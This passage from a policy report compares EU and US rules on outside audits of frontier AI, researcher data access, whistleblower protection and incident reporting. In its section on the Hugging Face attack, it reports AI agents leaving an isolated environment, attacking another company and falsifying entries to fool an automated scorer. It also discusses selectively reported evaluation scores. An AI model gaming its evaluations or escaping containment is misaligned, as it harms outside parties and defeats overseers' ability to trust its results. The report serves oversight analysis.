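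Meta may also dispute what those obligations are. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test a very capable model, but the Act's wording is weaker. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate such models and attack them to find weaknesses, and a recital mentions internal or independent external testing. The firm requirement for outside testers comes from the Code. If Meta relied on its own staff alone, the Commission would have to show that this fell short of the Act, not just of the Code, which Meta had refused to sign.

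The Commission enforces the rules. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge complaints, and the scientific panel can raise an alert, but the Act gives evaluators no comparable right. An evaluator who got five days instead of 20, or lost an account after an unwelcome finding, could write to the AI Office, but it might not act. Even so, a commitment that only an overstretched regulator can enforce is stronger than one the company can change on its own.

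### The right to platform data

The EU has already tried giving researchers a legal right to company data through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get a platform's public data without going through a regulator, but a regulator must vet them before they can get internal data.

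Researchers could first seek vetting on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against them. Applications go to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which for many American companies is Ireland. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.

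The platform then has 15 days to object, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to rule on it. A company can't refuse because a study might embarrass it, and the regulator can overrule its claims about what is confidential. None of the agreements at OpenAI or Anthropic lets someone independent decide what is confidential.

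Enforcement so far has mostly concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. It had opened that case two years earlier, so the fine came too late for researchers who wanted X's data for a study in 2023.

Article 40 may apply to at least one chatbot, ChatGPT. In April 2026 the Commission said that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the Act, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*. If the Commission formally designates it, Article 40 would apply four months later. Article 40 may also cover chatbots built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, as part of that platform. Claude is not built into such a platform, and Article 40 clearly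 does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

For ChatGPT, the right could cover some evaluation data. The detailed rules mention the results of tests that a platform ran on new features before launch. A researcher might therefore ask for OpenAI's records of how often the search function gave dangerous advice in testing. Records of a cyber test on an unreleased checkpoint would be much harder to obtain, because they concern the model rather than the service.

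### Would it be fast enough?

Eighty working days are 112 calendar days. An objection and a ruling extend the wait to 142 days, before the platform has handed over anything. If Article 40 had covered GPT-5.6 Sol, and a researcher had applied on the day the first partners received it, the ruling could have come as late as 15 November 2026, about when OpenAI released the model's second successor.

Delay matters less for records than for access to a model, because a list of test runs doesn't change while the researcher waits. But after 142 days, buyers would have made their decisions, and the company could reply that any corrected figure described a product it no longer sold.

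Most of the delay comes from vetting each project separately. A regulator could instead approve a research group for a year and let it request a standard set of records on the day a system card appears. If the only remaining steps were the 15 days allowed for objections and the 15 days allowed for a ruling, the wait would be at most 30 days. The regulator would still need people who understand evaluation data well enough to judge a trade secrecy claim in 15 days, and the AI Office is already short of such staff.

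## United States laws and bills on outside audits

The European Commission can inspect a model, whereas American lawmakers have mostly required companies to publish more about how they manage risk. Illinois will also require the largest companies to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further than any state law.

The table compares two state laws with the federal bill. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the California law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the Senate's engrossed text of SB 315, from before the governor signed it, so the final Act may differ in detail. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate kinds of audit.

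| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force since January 2026 | Law, signed 6 July 2026 | Bill | Bill |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
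| Who may audit | No audit required | A competent third party, with no financial interest on either side | The same | An organisation with a federal licence |
| What the auditor may see | – | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, and the company may impose only narrow security rules |
| What the company publishes | Its safety framework, and a summary of risk tests at release | Also the redacted audit report, within 30 days of receiving it | The same as in Illinois | A redacted report at least every six months, within 30 days of receiving it |
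| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |
| When audits start | – | 1 January 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first suitable licence |

All of these rules apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The bill's spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales, which California's revenue test may not cover.

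New York's RAISE Act has much the same definitions and thresholds as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it requires no audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. Mondaq gives the act's start date as 1 January 2027, when most of the Illinois law also takes effect.

Two California bills from 2025 mainly concerned auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill had made audits of frontier developers compulsory by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* described the Illinois Act as the first US law to require them.

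Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). In early September, *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

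The Illinois law requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

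The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the law that contains these duties. That section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit could extend to evaluation data. If the invented 62 percent came from a hacking test that the company summarised at release, the auditor could request the list of attempts and find the eight crashed runs. But the law doesn't require the auditor to recompute a score, and a reasonable statement made in good faith doesn't break it. A score for ordinary programming would probably fall outside the audit.

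The company chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms, could audit Anthropic.

A company that redacts the report must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. But the engrossed text entitles the state agency and the attorney general only to the redacted report, so they can't easily judge whether a redaction was necessary.

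### What the federal bill would add

The bill's annual audit closely resembles the Illinois one, but it explicitly gives the auditor access to staff and systems. It is narrower in that it covers only whether a company follows its framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

The licensed verifier would have to decide whether the framework and safeguards meet the bill's standard, which is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if, for example, a verifier lost its independence from the AI industry or approved a model whose safeguards proved inadequate. Licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. This immunity would make the work less risky for small organisations, but losing the licence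 would then be the main penalty for careless work.

The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The verifier would also have to describe any material limits on its access. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary could inspect the full report and would have to rule within 30 days. Outside researchers could not start such a review themselves.

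If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the public might not see the first of these reports until late January 2029. The Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 30 June 2027, to write the licensing rules. If a verifier with capacity got its licence that same day, the largest companies would have until 30 June 2028 to hire a verifier. The first assessment could then take six months, and publication another 30 days.

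The bill would also stop states from setting their own requirements for audits, transparency and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees as whistleblowers if their work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, a term the law defines narrowly. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Companies may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone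 who uses it.

The list of protected recipients does not include outside assessors, so Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, couldn't rely on this chapter merely because he had talked to METR. But he believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring. If he was a covered employee, had made a protected report and could show that it probably contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet a demanding standard by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

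The Illinois text has similar rules on retaliation and internal channels, but not California's rule on the burden of proof. Neither law protects outside researchers who test a model without an invitation. These researchers remain subject to the company's terms of service and to hacking and copyright laws.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

Goyal and colleagues report that the July attack did not trigger SB 53's reporting rule. The rule gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers four kinds of incident:

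- **Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.** There is no public report of an injury from the attack.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** A cyberattack by unsupervised agents is on the law's list of dangerous conduct, but no known damage comes close to $1 billion.
- **Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but again there was no known injury.
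- **Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.** The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out.

The last of these is the least clear. Goyal and colleagues summarise the law as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, but the law's exception for evaluations covers only deception that the evaluation was meant to provoke. The agents were being tested on their ability to break into programs, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

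The agents falsified entries, apparently to fool the automated scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company decides both questions first. Members of the public, including Hugging Face, may also file a report, but the same definition applies.

SB 53 covers frontier models in internal use, so under that law it does not matter that most of the agents ran an unreleased research model. Specialists disagree about whether the EU's AI Act also covers models in internal use.

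Illinois requires a report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but the engrossed text has the same definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. New York's law probably leads to the same result, because Davis Wright Tremaine says the definitions closely match.

The FRONTIER Act would very likely have required a report, because its definition includes "loss of control" of a model without requiring an injury. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that leave an isolated environment and attack another company are a strong example. The developer would have had 72 hours to report once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If OpenAI had those facts on 20 July, when it copied the agents' message board, its report would have been due on 23 July.

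The Under Secretary could then have ordered an assessment by a licensed verifier, if OpenAI counted as a very large developer. OpenAI had excluded the quality of its safeguards from METR's investigation. A verifier would assess those safeguards, with access to staff and unredacted records, and OpenAI could not limit the assessment to agreed questions.

The public would learn much less from the incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information in annual reports from January 2027. The federal bill would set up a similar arrangement from 2028. Outsiders have already learned far more about the July attack from Hugging Face's disclosure and METR's investigation than they would from such a summary.

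### Four levels of assurance

The laws use the word "audit" without specifying how much confidence an audit should provide. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes fewer of the company's statements on trust.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
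|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, with its reasoning; a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in anything outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
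| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

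The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on investment that might not happen. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says about its own tests, so it would probably miss the eight crashed runs. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations and looks for selective reporting. The auditor could find the missing runs if the sample included that test.

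SB 53 requires no outside audit, so it doesn't reach even AAL-1. Large developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors and, at each release, report how much any took part. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

The Illinois audit is harder to place on the AAL scale. It includes a detailed assessment of internal controls, which goes beyond AAL-1's focus on a single system. But the auditor doesn't have to test a model, interview anyone or spend a minimum amount of time at the company. Both an audit close to AAL-2 and a week-long document review might therefore satisfy the law.

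The bill's licensed verifier would come closest to AAL-3, because it would assess the company continuously and could request whatever information was reasonably necessary. The regulations would still have to require work at that level. For example, the bill itself doesn't require a verifier to rerun the company's tests or examine a model's internals.

### An annual audit and a release decision

Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. They suggest reviewing a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident should prompt its own review, and software should continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as the settings of a public product.

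The state laws barely address the second kind of check, and they don't require outside testing before a model's release. SB 53 and SB 315 require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. In Illinois, the summaries must be in a format that software can read, "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would make models easier to compare, but a summary contains no transcripts or failed runs to recheck.

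A company can bind itself to more. If its framework promises that an outsider will test each model before release, skipping the test breaks the law. Suppose a company in Illinois released a model without the promised test on 1 February 2028, and the auditor reported this at the end of January 2029. The company could wait until the end of February to publish the finding, almost 13 months after the release. At OpenAI's recent pace, it could have released five more models by then. It could also have dropped the promise before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

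The federal bill would allow a faster response. If the verifier concluded that a new model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report to the company and the Under Secretary. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily stop the model's development, internal use or release. But the bill would not make a company wait for the verifier before launching a model, and its publication requirement would cover the regular reports, not the supplementary ones.

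### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

For now, outside testing of AI models before release in the United States depends on voluntary agreements. NIST announced the first federal testing agreements in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST's US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. But a company can decline to share a model, and the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no requirement to submit models to government testers before release.

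The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to the accord, so the accord may already have encouraged some outside work. A company that dismissed its auditor would face no fine under the accord, but Illinois could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

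### The case for and against compulsory audits

A legal duty to accept audits would put competitors on equal terms. A company that lets an auditor in voluntarily takes on the cost of the audit and the risk of a bad report, both of which a rival can avoid by refusing. An auditor with a legal right to records also has less reason to soften its findings to keep access. Under the Illinois law, a large developer couldn't quietly withdraw from an audit, as companies could from METR's spring assessment.

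The case against outside audits is strongest where the methods are immature. METR couldn't produce a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol that it trusted. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have the harder task of deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. No evaluation described so far measures both. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and a company could hire the more lenient one.

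There may also be too few auditors. Apollo's assessment of four claims at OpenAI takes six people four months, so one such team could complete at most three assessments a year. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly but warn against lowering standards to get there. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for a shortage, because the duty to hire a verifier begins only once at least one licensed organisation has capacity. But one organisation with capacity would not guarantee enough for every company that needed a verifier.

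Audits could become a formality if companies wrote undemanding frameworks and auditors confirmed that the companies had followed them. Illinois's fines do little to prevent this. The maximum for a first violation is about the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, and a superficial review that satisfies the law would cost less than either. The FRONTIER Act has stronger incentives because it sets fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation and minimum requirements for the frameworks.

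These objections apply less to checks of records than to judgements about acceptable risk. An auditor can already compare a published score with the list of attempts, or check whether a promised test took place. A law could require those checks for every new model now and leave judgements about risk until auditors have better methods. The Illinois audit gives auditors the access they need for such checks but lets them decide whether to recompute any results.
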